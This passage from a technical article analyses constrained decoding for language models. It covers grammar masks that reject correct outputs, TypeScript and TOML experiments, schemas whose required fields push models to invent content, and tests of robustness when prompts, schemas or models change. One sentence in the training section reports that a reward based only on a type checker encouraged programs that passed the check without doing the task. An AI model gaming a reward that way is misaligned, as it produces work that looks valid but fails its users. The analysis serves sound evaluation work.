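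For calculations and other multi-step problems, the reasoning should come before the mask. For anyone who controls the decoding program, the good option with the least overhead is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask once it produces the end token. Commercial services generally don't allow this, so their customers must choose between hidden reasoning, a reasoning field and a second call. Hidden reasoning is the natural first choice where it is available. A second call is the safest option for open-weight models and for long prose, if the delay is acceptable. CRANE justifies its more complicated prompt only when formal expressions occur throughout the reasoning. Generating several drafts is useful mainly when an application has the resources to take a vote among them.

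Results from the three newer closed models suggest that the choice matters less for models that have learned to reason well inside a format. Those three were small and inexpensive, and neither study tested the best systems of late 2026, which are far more capable.

A developer can find where an application loses accuracy by running the three conditions of *The Format Tax* on a few hundred questions and scoring the answers both strictly and leniently. If lenient accuracy falls as soon as the prompt mentions the format, the reasoning belongs outside the formatted output. If it falls only when the mask is applied, the usual causes are a missing reasoning field, an answer field that comes before the reasoning, or a rule that blocks the model's normal way of writing the answer. If only the strict score changes, the mask is making answers readable to the program without affecting how many problems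 the model solves.

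## When the constraint rules out good answers

A mask can help a model reach a correct answer only if the rule accepts that answer. People usually write a rule to block bad outputs and test whether it does. If it also blocks some good outputs, the mistake is harder to notice, because the model then writes something else that the rule accepts.

The version of the year-month rule that requires every year to begin with "20" rules out no correct dates for an archive that starts in 2005. But if the model is given an article from December 1999, the mask blocks "1999-12" and forces the model to choose a month from this century, so the record parses but has the wrong date.

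### Three sets of outputs

Biagiola and colleagues explain such failures by comparing three sets: the outputs the model is likely to write, the outputs the user wants, and the outputs the rule accepts. An output that the model is likely to write can fare in four ways:

| | The rule accepts it | The rule rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants it | Nothing changes | The model has to write something else |
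| The user doesn't want it | The error gets through | The mask prevents an error |

An incomplete constraint does harm only when it rejects good outputs that the model would otherwise have written. For example, a checker that supports only Java 8 works well for producing Java 25 programs if the model has learned only Java 8.

Biagiola and colleagues call the fit between the three sets "alignment", but "match" is clearer because in AI safety "alignment" usually means that a model's aims agree with people's. They define the match as the number of outputs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. This is hard to apply because the sets can be infinite. It also gives a program that the model writes once in a thousand attempts the same weight as the one it writes most often. A more practical measure is the share of the model's good outputs that the rule rejects.

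Even that share doesn't determine how much accuracy falls. Suppose that for one problem, a model's outputs have these probabilities:

- good and accepted by the rule: 0.60
- good but rejected: 0.20
- bad but accepted: 0.15
- bad and rejected: 0.05

Without a mask, 80% of outputs are good. The conditioned distribution keeps only the accepted outputs, of which 0.60 / 0.75 = 80% are good, so the share of good outputs stays the same even though the constraint rejects a quarter of the good ones. Ordinary masking can produce a much lower share, because the model has to continue from text that was leading to a blocked ending.

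### Type checking in TypeScript

To measure the harm, Biagiola and colleagues used the checker from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025). The checker tracks the names a TypeScript program has defined and their types, and allows a token only if the program can still become well typed. It covers most of the language, but not imports, user-defined types or forward references (calls to functions defined later in the file).

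Six models solved the 159 HumanEval problems at three temperatures, ten times each. Two of them also solved 390 problems from MBPP. A program had to pass every test, within a limit of 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. These are the percentages for HumanEval at the lowest temperature, 0.1:

| Model | Passed, no constraint | Passed, type constraint | Hit a limit under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
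| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 4.4 |

Unconstrained code had the higher average in all 24 combinations of model, problem set and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The constraint helped some weaker models write code that compiles. At temperature 1.0, for example, it raised the share of CodeLlama's programs that compiled from 85.5% to 92.0%, but not the share that passed the tests.

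Biagiola and colleagues attribute the lower scores to programs that hit a limit. That could account for most of the loss in the Gemma models, but it explains at most 3.5 of the 10 points Qwen lost, even if every Qwen program that hit a limit would otherwise have passed. Checker crashes account for some of the rest. The share of Qwen's programs that compiled but failed the tests also rose, from 15.8% to 18.6%.

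One HumanEval problem shows how a valid program can go wrong. The task is to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) from 1 to n. Without a constraint, Gemma-2-2B wrote a loop that calls `isPalindrome` and defined that function below the loop, which is legal TypeScript. With the constraint:

1. The model writes "is". The mask allows this because some built-in functions, such as `isNaN`, also begin with "is".
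2. The mask blocks the rest of "isPalindrome", because the program hasn't defined that function yet.
3. The model completes the name as `isNaN`, a function that tests whether a value is "not a number".
4. The model then tries to write the missing logic in a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls.

The result compiles, but `isNaN` is false for every whole number, so the loop counts nothing. In other cases, the same forced choice made the model repeat itself until it reached a limit. A similar forced choice turned `matrix_rank` into `matrix_power` in the tests by Li and colleagues, but `matrix_rank` no longer existed, whereas `isPalindrome` would have worked.

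Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a constraint, the checker rejected 982, or 23%. Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its own programs. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely than the unconstrained ones on 22% of problems, on average, and more likely on only 2%. On problems that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the constraint, the likelihoods did not differ significantly. One would expect this if the checker does harm on the problems where it blocks the model's usual solution.

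### Why an earlier study found a benefit

Mündler and colleagues had reported the opposite result with the same checker and the same six models. Qwen's score on HumanEval rose from 79.6% to 81.8% with the constraint, and every other score rose too.

Their setup explains much of the disagreement. To imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used constrained decoding only to replace the others. A program that doesn't compile fails its tests, so replacing it can't lower the score. Of the 21 Qwen programs that compiled only after replacement, 15 also passed the tests. The comparison still favors the constrained method somewhat, because it got a second attempt and the unconstrained model didn't. A second unconstrained attempt would also have fixed some of these programs.

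Their checker also rejects some legal programs on purpose. It requires a type for every function parameter, though TypeScript can often infer one, because they found that generated code often fails to compile when these types are missing. The restriction is probably still useful, since the model can easily add the type and avoid an error.

### One optional space

TypeScript is too complicated for a checker that is both sound and complete, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files with lines such as `port = 8080`. They wrote a grammar that accepts every syntactically correct TOML file, then removed one feature at a time. Three models had to produce 100 documents from written specifications, ten times each. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference document.

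| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys (`a.b = 1`) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of the documents it wrote without constraints failed to parse. The 80-billion-parameter model made almost no syntax errors, so it had nothing to gain. Forbidding comments or dotted keys made no real difference to any model, evidently because these documents didn't need them.

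Forbidding the space before the equals sign severely hurt the largest model's performance, even though `port= 8080` means the same as `port = 8080`. How much a rule restricts the output is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A rule that forbids all optional spaces accepts fewer documents than one that forbids only the space before the equals sign, yet two of the three models did better under the stricter rule. Perhaps the models have often seen the compact style `port=8080`, while a file that mixes the two styles makes them keep predicting the forbidden space.

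Other evidence indicates that spaces affect models' answers. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) had eight models rate pairs of texts under a grammar, for example by giving a similarity score from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B scored "train" and "underground" differently depending on whether the grammar's tokens were plain digits or digits with a space in front. Tokens with the space improved performance by 5% to 10%, although not for the Phi models.

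### How much is due to the time limit

The fall from 62.5% to 1.9% depends partly on how Biagiola and colleagues ran the test. They limited each document to 512 tokens and 60 seconds. Under the rule against a space before the equals sign, 86.5% of the large model's outputs ran out of time and another 10.6% ran out of tokens. Even without a constraint, 8.3% ran out of time, which means the model generated those outputs at fewer than about 8.5 tokens per second and was already slow on this setup.

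The checking method may have slowed it further. The program uses an add-on to llama.cpp to check candidate tokens against the grammar one at a time. This is quick when the first candidate passes, but takes longer when the model's most likely tokens are all blocked, as they may be wherever the model would normally put a space. An engine that computes the whole mask at once would avoid this delay.

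Slow checking can't explain everything, though. None of Gemma-2-2B's outputs ran out of time under the same rule, but 62.5% ran out of tokens, so the small model often failed to stop writing. Qwen-2.5-32B never reached either limit and scored almost as well as before. The large model's score therefore probably reflects both runaway text and slow software, in unknown proportions. Rerunning the test with a precomputed mask and a longer time limit would separate the two effects.

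Slow software is a less likely explanation for the TypeScript results. In the tests by Mündler and colleagues, the median program took 5 to 12 seconds with the same checker, far below the 300-second limit. They also found that programs that never finished were usually stuck in a loop. This can happen even when the checker is right to block a token. In one case, it stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number, and the model instead wrote a long chain of conversions to text and back.

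### Widening the rule or training the model

The most direct remedy is to make the rule accept more good outputs. The TOML results show that allowing a single optional space can be enough.

Biagiola and colleagues argue that a designer who can't have both soundness and completeness should put soundness first, because the guarantee depends on soundness, but their own results give reason to hesitate. The TOML grammar was complete but not sound, since it allowed duplicate keys, and it either helped or did no harm. The TypeScript checker was nearly sound but incomplete, and it lowered scores. When a compiler or validator can check the finished output, it will catch the errors that an overly permissive rule lets through, but it can't recover the good programs that an overly strict rule blocked.

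A fallback avoids most of the harm without changing the rule. The model first writes freely, the compiler checks the result, and constrained decoding replaces only the programs that fail, as in the experiment by Mündler and colleagues. A strong model rarely needs the second attempt. Only 1.9% of Qwen's programs failed to compile at temperature 0.1, so the fallback can raise its score by at most 1.9 percentage points.

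Another option is to train the model to write what the rule accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. They selected problems on which fewer than 10% of a model's solutions passed the checker, about a quarter of each set, and rewarded the model whenever a new solution passed. These are the percentages of programs that passed all tests at temperature 0.1, before and after training:

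| Model and problems | No constraint | Type constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 50.4 → 48.5 | 44.9 → 46.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 82.0 | 72.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 76.3 |

Training recovered more than half of the score Qwen lost under the constraint. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores closed mainly because the unconstrained score fell. The reward depended only on the checker, so it encouraged programs that passed whether or not they did the task. In every row, the trained model with the constraint still scored below the original model without it. The training problems came from the same sets as the test problems, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

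A designer can also change the target language. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) designed sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua that requires programs to declare types. sLua is simple enough that their checker can block incorrect programs while allowing every correct one. This suits a video game that needs short scripts to run without a programmer's help. But a model that learned ordinary Lua may still favor features that sLua lacks.

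### Testing a rule on known good outputs

The official JSON Schema test suite offers a way to test completeness. Each schema comes with examples marked valid or invalid, and Geng and colleagues required an engine to be able to generate every valid example and block every invalid one. The suite has 45 categories, each covering a feature or group of features. The table counts the categories in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

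| Engine | Couldn't process a schema | Blocked a valid example | Allowed an invalid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

These tests show whether an engine enforces a schema faithfully. They can't show whether the schema itself suits the task, so a developer also needs to test the rule on outputs from the actual application:

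1. Collect good outputs that don't depend on the rule. Records that people have already approved are useful, but the most informative source is the model itself. Run it without a mask on a few hundred real inputs, and keep the outputs that a compiler, a test or a person accepts.
2. Feed each output through the mask in the tokens the model used, and record the first token it blocks, if any.
3. Calculate the share of outputs that the rule rejects, both overall and for each type of input. A low average can hide a type for which the rule rejects nearly everything.
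4. Sort the rejected outputs by the blocked token. A comma inside a number, a space or the name of a function defined later each points to a specific gap in the rule.
5. Widen the rule and repeat the test. Then damage some good outputs, for example by deleting a bracket, and check that the rule still rejects them.
6. Run the application with and without the mask, under its real time and token limits, and compare how many answers are correct and how many never finish.

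The number of examples limits how low a rejection rate the test can establish. If the rule accepts all of 300 randomly chosen good outputs, one can be about 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 1% of such outputs. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of examples, so if the rule accepts all of 30 examples, the bound is 10%.

The test can continue after the application goes into use if a program logs every step at which the model gave most of its probability to a blocked token. Many of these tokens will be errors that the mask rightly prevented, but if the same token keeps appearing in the log, someone should check whether the rule is wrong.

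Running this test on the newspaper archive might show that the model often answers "earthquake", which isn't one of the five allowed labels (fire, flood, frost, storm and strike). Adding "earthquake" to the list would fix that, but an article about a chess tournament would still have no correct label.

### Required fields with no "unknown" option

A required field forces the model to give a value even when the input doesn't contain one. If the field accepts only values from a closed list, the mask blocks an honest answer such as "unknown" unless the list includes it. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required in its structured outputs, although a field can accept null, the JSON value for "nothing". OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model can invent content to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it.

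*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one test, models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post that had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the input didn't include the text of any reply. Any claim about what people thought was therefore an invention. Each model answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, and in JSON that required a concrete value in every field. The table gives the percentage of answers with invented content for six of the 13 models.

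| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

When the schema required a value, ten of the 13 models invented content every time. GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that the format was responsible, because it almost never invented anything when answering in prose. Most of the other models often invented content in prose too, so the format explains only a small part of their problem.

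These results come from prompts that requested a format, without a mask. Haiku scored 0% because it ignored the schema and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A mask would have blocked that explanation. Usman also ran five open-weight models with a mask. When the schema had no option for reporting insufficient evidence, the mask left the models almost no alternative to inventing content, and they did so in 98% to 100% of trials. But they still invented content in 100% of trials when the mask allowed "insufficient evidence" or null. In 200 trials, they never used that option for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample quotation. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, after filling in the other fields.

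A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to choose from a closed list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. That phrase is accurate, but a program that expects a quotation may display it as the customer's words. When the transcript was available, the models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals and disclaimers weren't just general caution.

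Prompt instructions didn't reliably stop models from inventing values. Telling them not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six models tested with required fields, though this test ran only ten trials per model. All the inputs were artificial and in English, and another language model judged the prose answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real documents.

Some prompts even call for a made-up value. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, requires the model to fill a missing text field with "#" and a missing choice with the first option on the list, unless the schema gives a default. A program can recognize the "#", but a model following the same instruction would label the chess tournament in the newspaper archive "fire", and nobody could distinguish that record from a report of a real fire.

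Validity is weak evidence that a record's values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of values right when extracting them from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. Valid output can also be harmful, because a mask that checks only form will allow a threat that is correctly formatted.

The simplest fix is to add "unknown" to every closed list and let other fields be null. For inputs that may contain nothing useful, a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data* suggests letting the model choose between the normal record and a short one that reports insufficient information. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so it has to go inside a field. Some models never used the option they were given, so the test inputs should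 include some with the answer removed. If the model still fills in the fields for those inputs, the program can first make a separate call to check whether the input contains the information, and skip the extraction if it doesn't.

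## Testing consistency and robustness when conditions change

Developers test a system on the inputs they have. Later, customers phrase their questions differently, the company renames its products, or the provider replaces the model. The mask doesn't depend on the prompt, so every record still parses, and a format check won't detect an increase in wrong answers.

Each kind of change leaves a different question open, so a test should vary one at a time:

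| What changes | What the mask still guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or subject of the input | The same outputs are valid | Whether the answer is right, and whether the rule has a place for it |
| Combination of familiar parts | Every combination the rule describes stays available | Whether the model picks the right one, and whether the rule describes it |
| Schema or list | The output fits the version the program compiled | Whether that version is current, and whether the model understands what is new |
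| Model | The same texts are valid, once a program has rebuilt the masks for the new vocabulary | Accuracy, and how well the rule suits the new model's habits |
| Temperature | Every finished output is valid | Whether two runs give the same answer |

The middle column assumes that the mask is correct and the output finishes. A rule can also become outdated even if nobody changes it, or have gaps from the start. For example, the household-robot rules were pieced together from incomplete information and rejected 17 of 100 reference plans.

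### Models with little training data

Before large pretrained models, a natural way to test a constraint under harder conditions was to train the model on fewer examples. Deutsch and colleagues did this in 2019 for the task of labelling who did what to whom. The constraints helped most when the model had seen 40% of the training data or less. With half the data, the constrained model did about as well as the unconstrained model with all of it. The rules supplied knowledge that the model would otherwise have had to learn from examples, such as the fact that a verb can't have two separate agents.

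Some rules are much easier to learn than others. A parser trained on only 5% of the data balanced its brackets in over 94% of its trees. When trained on the full set of roughly 40,000 trees, it still produced the wrong number of words in about 7% of its outputs.

The unconstrained parser scored slightly higher than the constrained one, but the two scores covered different sets of sentences. The standard scoring tool ignores invalid trees, which come mostly from long sentences. The unconstrained parser was therefore scored mainly on shorter, easier sentences, while the constrained parser was scored on every sentence. Any comparison that counts only valid outputs can be biased in this way.

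These were small models trained for a single task. Current models are trained on a great deal of JSON, so the low-data results are now most relevant to formats that are private to one company or rare in public text.

### New wordings of the prompt

In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. Each model had to join the last letters of four names and was given nine versions of the instructions. The table shows the mean percentage correct and the standard deviation across the nine versions. The first two columns show results for the same free-text answers, scored in two ways.

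| Model | Free text, program looks for a fixed phrase | Free text, second model extracts the answer | Constrained JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4 ± 29.9 | 62.9 ± 5.6 | 69.1 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.6 ± 1.6 | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 71.6 ± 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.9 ± 1.2 | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 77 ± 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 ± 17.4 | 69.4 ± 11.4 | 78.4 ± 7.9 |

The mask seems to have made the smallest model's accuracy higher and far more stable. Most of the instability without it came from extracting the answers from the output, not from the reasoning. The extraction program looked for a phrase such as "answer is:" and found a usable answer in only 36% of the model's outputs. When a second model extracted the answers from the same outputs, the standard deviation fell from 29.9 to 5.6 without any mask. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, bringing the free-text result to 58.7 ± 2.7.

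For Qwen3.5-4B, the mask lowered average accuracy by ten points. A format check would have missed this, because the share of outputs that parsed rose from 99% to 100%. The average also doesn't show how unevenly accuracy fell across wordings. Eight wordings at 81% and one at 0% would give 72 ± 27, while six at 91% and three at 33% would give nearly the same result, 72 ± 29. A developer who tried only one or two wordings could easily have missed the problem.

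The likely cause is a conflict between the prompt and the mask. Both conditions used the same prompts, which asked for an answer in ordinary text, but the mask forced the model to write JSON, which the prompts never mentioned. In October, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the January figures and added a version whose prompt asked for JSON. With that prompt and the mask, Qwen3.5-4B scored 87.3 ± 0.9 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.9 ± 0.3. The new version also used different field names and three wordings instead of nine, so asking for JSON may not explain the whole improvement.

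A small spread isn't always a good result. Under the same change, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 45.4 ± 19.1 to 9.8 ± 1.1, and its scores became more consistent only because it failed with every wording.

The October paper also allows a cleaner comparison, in which the prompt stays the same and only the mask changes. These results are for the GSM8K school mathematics problems:

| Model and layout | Free outputs that parsed (%) | Correct, no mask (%) | Correct, with mask (%) |
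|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all in JSON | 28.5 | 17.6 ± 24.8 | 63.4 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, all in JSON | 62.6 | 56.7 ± 22.4 | 90.9 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, free reasoning first | 63.1 | 47.1 ± 28.4 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, all in JSON | 98.4 | 76.7 ± 1.6 | 77.1 ± 1.5 |

The mask removed nearly all the variation where some wordings had led the model to break the format, but it can't remove variation in the reasoning itself. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-8B scored 72.1 ± 10.5 when it reasoned freely and then formatted its answer in a second pass, and 73.5 ± 10.6 with a mask on that second pass.

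### Longer inputs made of familiar parts

Joining the last letters of eight names takes the same skills as joining those of four. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on eight names and changed the rule to require an answer of exactly eight letters. The new names also look less common, with Homoh and Bjarndis in place of Becky and Eliza. The next table averages the results of ten models that reasoned freely before giving a short JSON answer.

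| | Four names (% correct) | Eight names (% correct) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 64.6 | 34.3 | −30.3 |
| Mask for format and number of letters | 74.5 | 43.1 | −31.4 |

The mask raised accuracy by 9.9 points on the original task and 8.8 on the harder one, so it still helped after the shift but did not reduce the drop in accuracy. With the format mask on, at least 99.6% of every model's outputs on the eight-name task parsed, so checking validity would not have revealed how far accuracy had dropped.

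Doubling the length explains only part of the drop. If a model had the same independent chance of a mistake on each letter, going from four letters to eight would square its accuracy. Llama 3 8B would fall from 71.0% to about 50%, but it fell to 28.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, would fall from 95.7% to about 92%, but it fell to 83.9%. The unfamiliar names, or having to track a longer list, must have added to the difficulty.

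If the developer had left the old rule in place, the mask would have forced a four-letter answer to every eight-name question, so every output would have been wrong even though it followed the rule.

### Questions that fit no template

Companies often ask their databases the same kind of question again and again. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, built a system called TeCoD around this habit:

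1. Take past questions whose SQL queries an expert has checked, and replace the names, dates and numbers in each query with blanks. The result is a template.
2. When a new question arrives, use a small trained model to decide whether it fits one of the templates.
3. If it does, apply a mask that enforces the template, so that the language model only fills in the blanks.
4. If it doesn't, let the language model write the query freely, with some similar examples in the prompt.

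The main test used BIRD, a set of questions about 11 databases. For half of the questions, another model wrote a stored question with different wording and values, so a matching template existed but the text was new. The table gives the percentage of these questions for which the query returned the right result.

| Model | Three examples in the prompt | Template suggested in the prompt | Template enforced by the mask |
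|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.7 | 54.6 | 86.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder 14B | 79.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |

The method works well on new wordings of an old question. The strongest model did slightly better when the prompt only suggested the template than when a mask enforced it. Jivani and colleagues think this is because a capable model can ignore a suggested template if the system has chosen the wrong one.

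TeCoD lowered accuracy by 3% to 7% on questions that fit no template, which may use familiar tables and columns but combine them in a way that no stored query does. Accuracy fell because the matching model correctly rejected only 89% of these questions on BIRD and forced the other 11% into a template that could not give the right query. The language models would otherwise have answered about half of these questions correctly, so the expected loss is about 5.5 points (11% of 50%), in the middle of the reported range. Adding examples to the prompt is safer, since it raised accuracy by almost 20% on questions with a template and by 2% on the others.

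Whether TeCoD helps overall therefore depends on how many questions recur. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mask gained 15.3 points over examples on matching questions. If it loses 3 to 7 points on the rest, the system improves results overall if more than about 16% to 31% of questions have a template. For the 14-billion-parameter model, which gains less, the break-even point is 27% to 46%. Jivani and colleagues examined the workload of a large bank and estimated that more than half of its queries would match an earlier one. That leaves a comfortable margin, but a new product line or a reorganized database could lower the share of matching questions enough to eliminate it, even though every query would still be valid SQL.

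A change of language can also expose a gap in the rule. In one test question, the model had to put the French phrase "Huitième édition" in quotation marks. It wrote two closing marks in a row, which in SQL represent a quotation mark inside the text, so the text field stayed open and the model kept writing pieces of SQL inside it. Jivani and colleagues noticed such failures especially with characters outside basic English text.

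### A changing list of services

When a list of permitted names changes, a developer can update the automaton immediately. If a company withdraws a service, deleting its name from the prefix tree prevents the model from recommending it again. Adding a name is just as easy, but this only permits the model to recommend the new service, and the model may have no information about what that service does.

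*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoRec, a system that reads a description of an app and lists the web services needed to build it. A prefix tree limits the list to services that exist and prevents repetition. EvoRec adds knowledge of new services through model editing, which changes a small part of the model's weights to store a new association without retraining the whole model.

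Fan and colleagues sorted the apps by release date and divided them into three periods to imitate the passage of time. They trained a model on the first period and tested it on the last. The model did much worse when the test included only apps that use at least one new service. Fine-tuning it on one example of each new service helped somewhat, but EvoRec did best, with a reported advantage of 22.3% over fine-tuning.

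This comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect when conditions change, because no two of the three systems differ only in the mask. Recall here is the share of needed services that appear among the first five suggestions. On an ordinary split of the data, removing the mask cut recall from 68.5% to 22.4%, while removing the model editing cut it only to 66.3%. The relative effects could be quite different for new services, because the model lacks the knowledge of them that editing provides.

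The focus on recall also makes the system look better than it is, because recall doesn't count wrong suggestions. On the ordinary split, EvoRec had higher recall than a fine-tuned model (68.5% against 61.7%), but only 23.3% of its suggestions were right, compared with 66.9% of the fine-tuned model's. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can make it harder for the model to end its list. A longer list will usually contain more of the right services but also more wrong ones.

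Moving the system to a new kind of data, code, caused another problem. The tokenizer often merged the characters "()," into one token, but the automaton required the comma to be a separate token. When this happened, the system stopped after a single function name. Fan and colleagues fixed this by separating the names with a special token instead of a comma.

### Small edits to a rule, and a different model

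A developer may reformat a rule without meaning to change its effect. SQL, for example, ignores extra spaces between words. Jivani and colleagues gave each model the correct template for every BIRD question but altered how it was written. In this test, the mask enforced the template's exact spelling and spacing.

| Model | Original template (% correct) | Keywords in lower case | Two to five spaces between words |
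|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 91.2 | 90.6 | 32.1 |
| CodeS-15B | 92.6 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 85.5 | 86.8 | 83.7 |

The structure of the query was right in every case, so the extra errors came from filling in the blanks. The spaces barely affected Granite's accuracy, while CodeS-1B lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers. A developer who tested the new template only on Granite would have concluded that spacing doesn't matter. Letting the rule accept any reasonable spacing and capitalization fixes the problem, because each model can then write in its usual style. With such a rule, the four models scored between 88% and 92%, and the spacing of the stored template no longer mattered.

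A new model needs a new test, even if it is better in general and the rule stays the same. GPT-5.4 nano, for instance, did far worse than its predecessor at competition mathematics under an XML mask.

### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature can change which valid answer the model gives, but doesn't affect validity. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, a wrong but valid answer 0.20, and an invalid answer 0.20, treating each as one token. At a temperature of 1, masking out the invalid answer raises the other two to 75% and 25%. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability before rescaling, which lowers the right answer's share to 63%. The chance that two runs agree drops from 62.5% to about 54%.

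How much a mask helps at high temperature depends on how many of the errors come from malformed output. Under random sampling, the diffusion model Dream-7B lost most of its accuracy to malformed JSON, and a mask recovered nearly all of the loss. If a higher temperature instead makes a model pick well-formed wrong answers more often, a mask cannot block them.

### How validity can hide a failure

In an invented example, 95% of a model's unconstrained outputs are valid before the inputs change, and 90% of those valid outputs are correct. The mask leaves the valid outputs unchanged and turns the other 5% into valid ones, of which 40% are correct. After the inputs change, 70% of unconstrained outputs are valid and 60% of those are correct, while only 20% of the repaired outputs are correct.

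| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, no mask | 95% | 70% |
| Correct and valid, no mask | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% | 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% |
| Valid, with mask | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, with mask | 0.855 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 87.5% | 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 48% |

Accuracy falls from 87.5% to 48% with the mask on, while validity stays at 100%. If the mask had been off, parse failures would have risen from 5% to 30% of outputs, and someone would probably have noticed the problem within a day.

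The gain from masking is also misleading on its own. It rises from 2 points before the change to 6 points after it, which would suggest that the system had improved.

The mask doesn't cause this decline, since the unconstrained model declines even more. But masking removes the parsing errors that used to alert the developer to it, so the developer needs another way to detect it.

### Allowed mass as a warning

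The allowed mass, which is the total probability the model gives to tokens the automaton permits, may be a useful measure of robustness because it changes with the question. If unfamiliar inputs make the model drift from the required format, it puts more probability on blocked tokens, and the allowed mass drops even though the output remains valid.

The product formula gives an exact link between the allowed masses and V, the share of outputs that would have been valid without the mask. If a program multiplies the allowed masses of each masked output and averages these products over many outputs, the expected result is

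Σ q(x) × (Z_1 Z_2 ... Z_n) = Σ p(x) = V,

where q(x) and p(x) are an output's probabilities with and without the mask, and the sums run over all valid outputs. The 17 bit strings confirm this: half of the masked outputs have a product of 1/16 and half have a product of 1, so the average is 17/32, which is the total probability of the valid strings.

A developer can therefore leave the mask on and still estimate how often the model would have followed the format without it. In a system like the invented example, the average product would fall from about 0.95 to 0.70. This estimate is at least as precise as running the model without a mask the same number of times, because each product is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. With 300 outputs, the standard error at 0.70 is at most 2.6 percentage points.

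The formula holds for random sampling at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature, it estimates how often the unconstrained model's output would be valid at that temperature. Outputs that never finish count as zero. In the example with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the allowed mass from 80% to 73% for the same input. Comparisons over time should therefore keep the temperature fixed.

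There is only indirect evidence on whether a drop in allowed mass predicts wrong answers. Fan and colleagues compared the tokens their model would have chosen without the mask with those it chose under it. As the share of valid unmasked choices fell, the mask led the model to choose tokens to which it assigned lower probability. When only 20% were valid, the average loss was about 0.5 in log-probability, so the typical chosen token was about 60% as likely as the model's first choice (assuming natural logarithms). Both quantities measure how far the model strays from the rule, but the analysis doesn't test whether either predicts correct recommendations, or follow them from one period to the next.

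The older results of Deutsch and colleagues come a little closer to testing changed conditions. Their program enforced a rule only after the model had broken it, so it recorded how often enforcement was needed. With all the training data, 80% of sentences needed none. With 30% of the data, the figure was 72%, and the constraints improved accuracy more. The weaker model therefore needed enforcement slightly more often, but the experiment varied the amount of training data, not the inputs.

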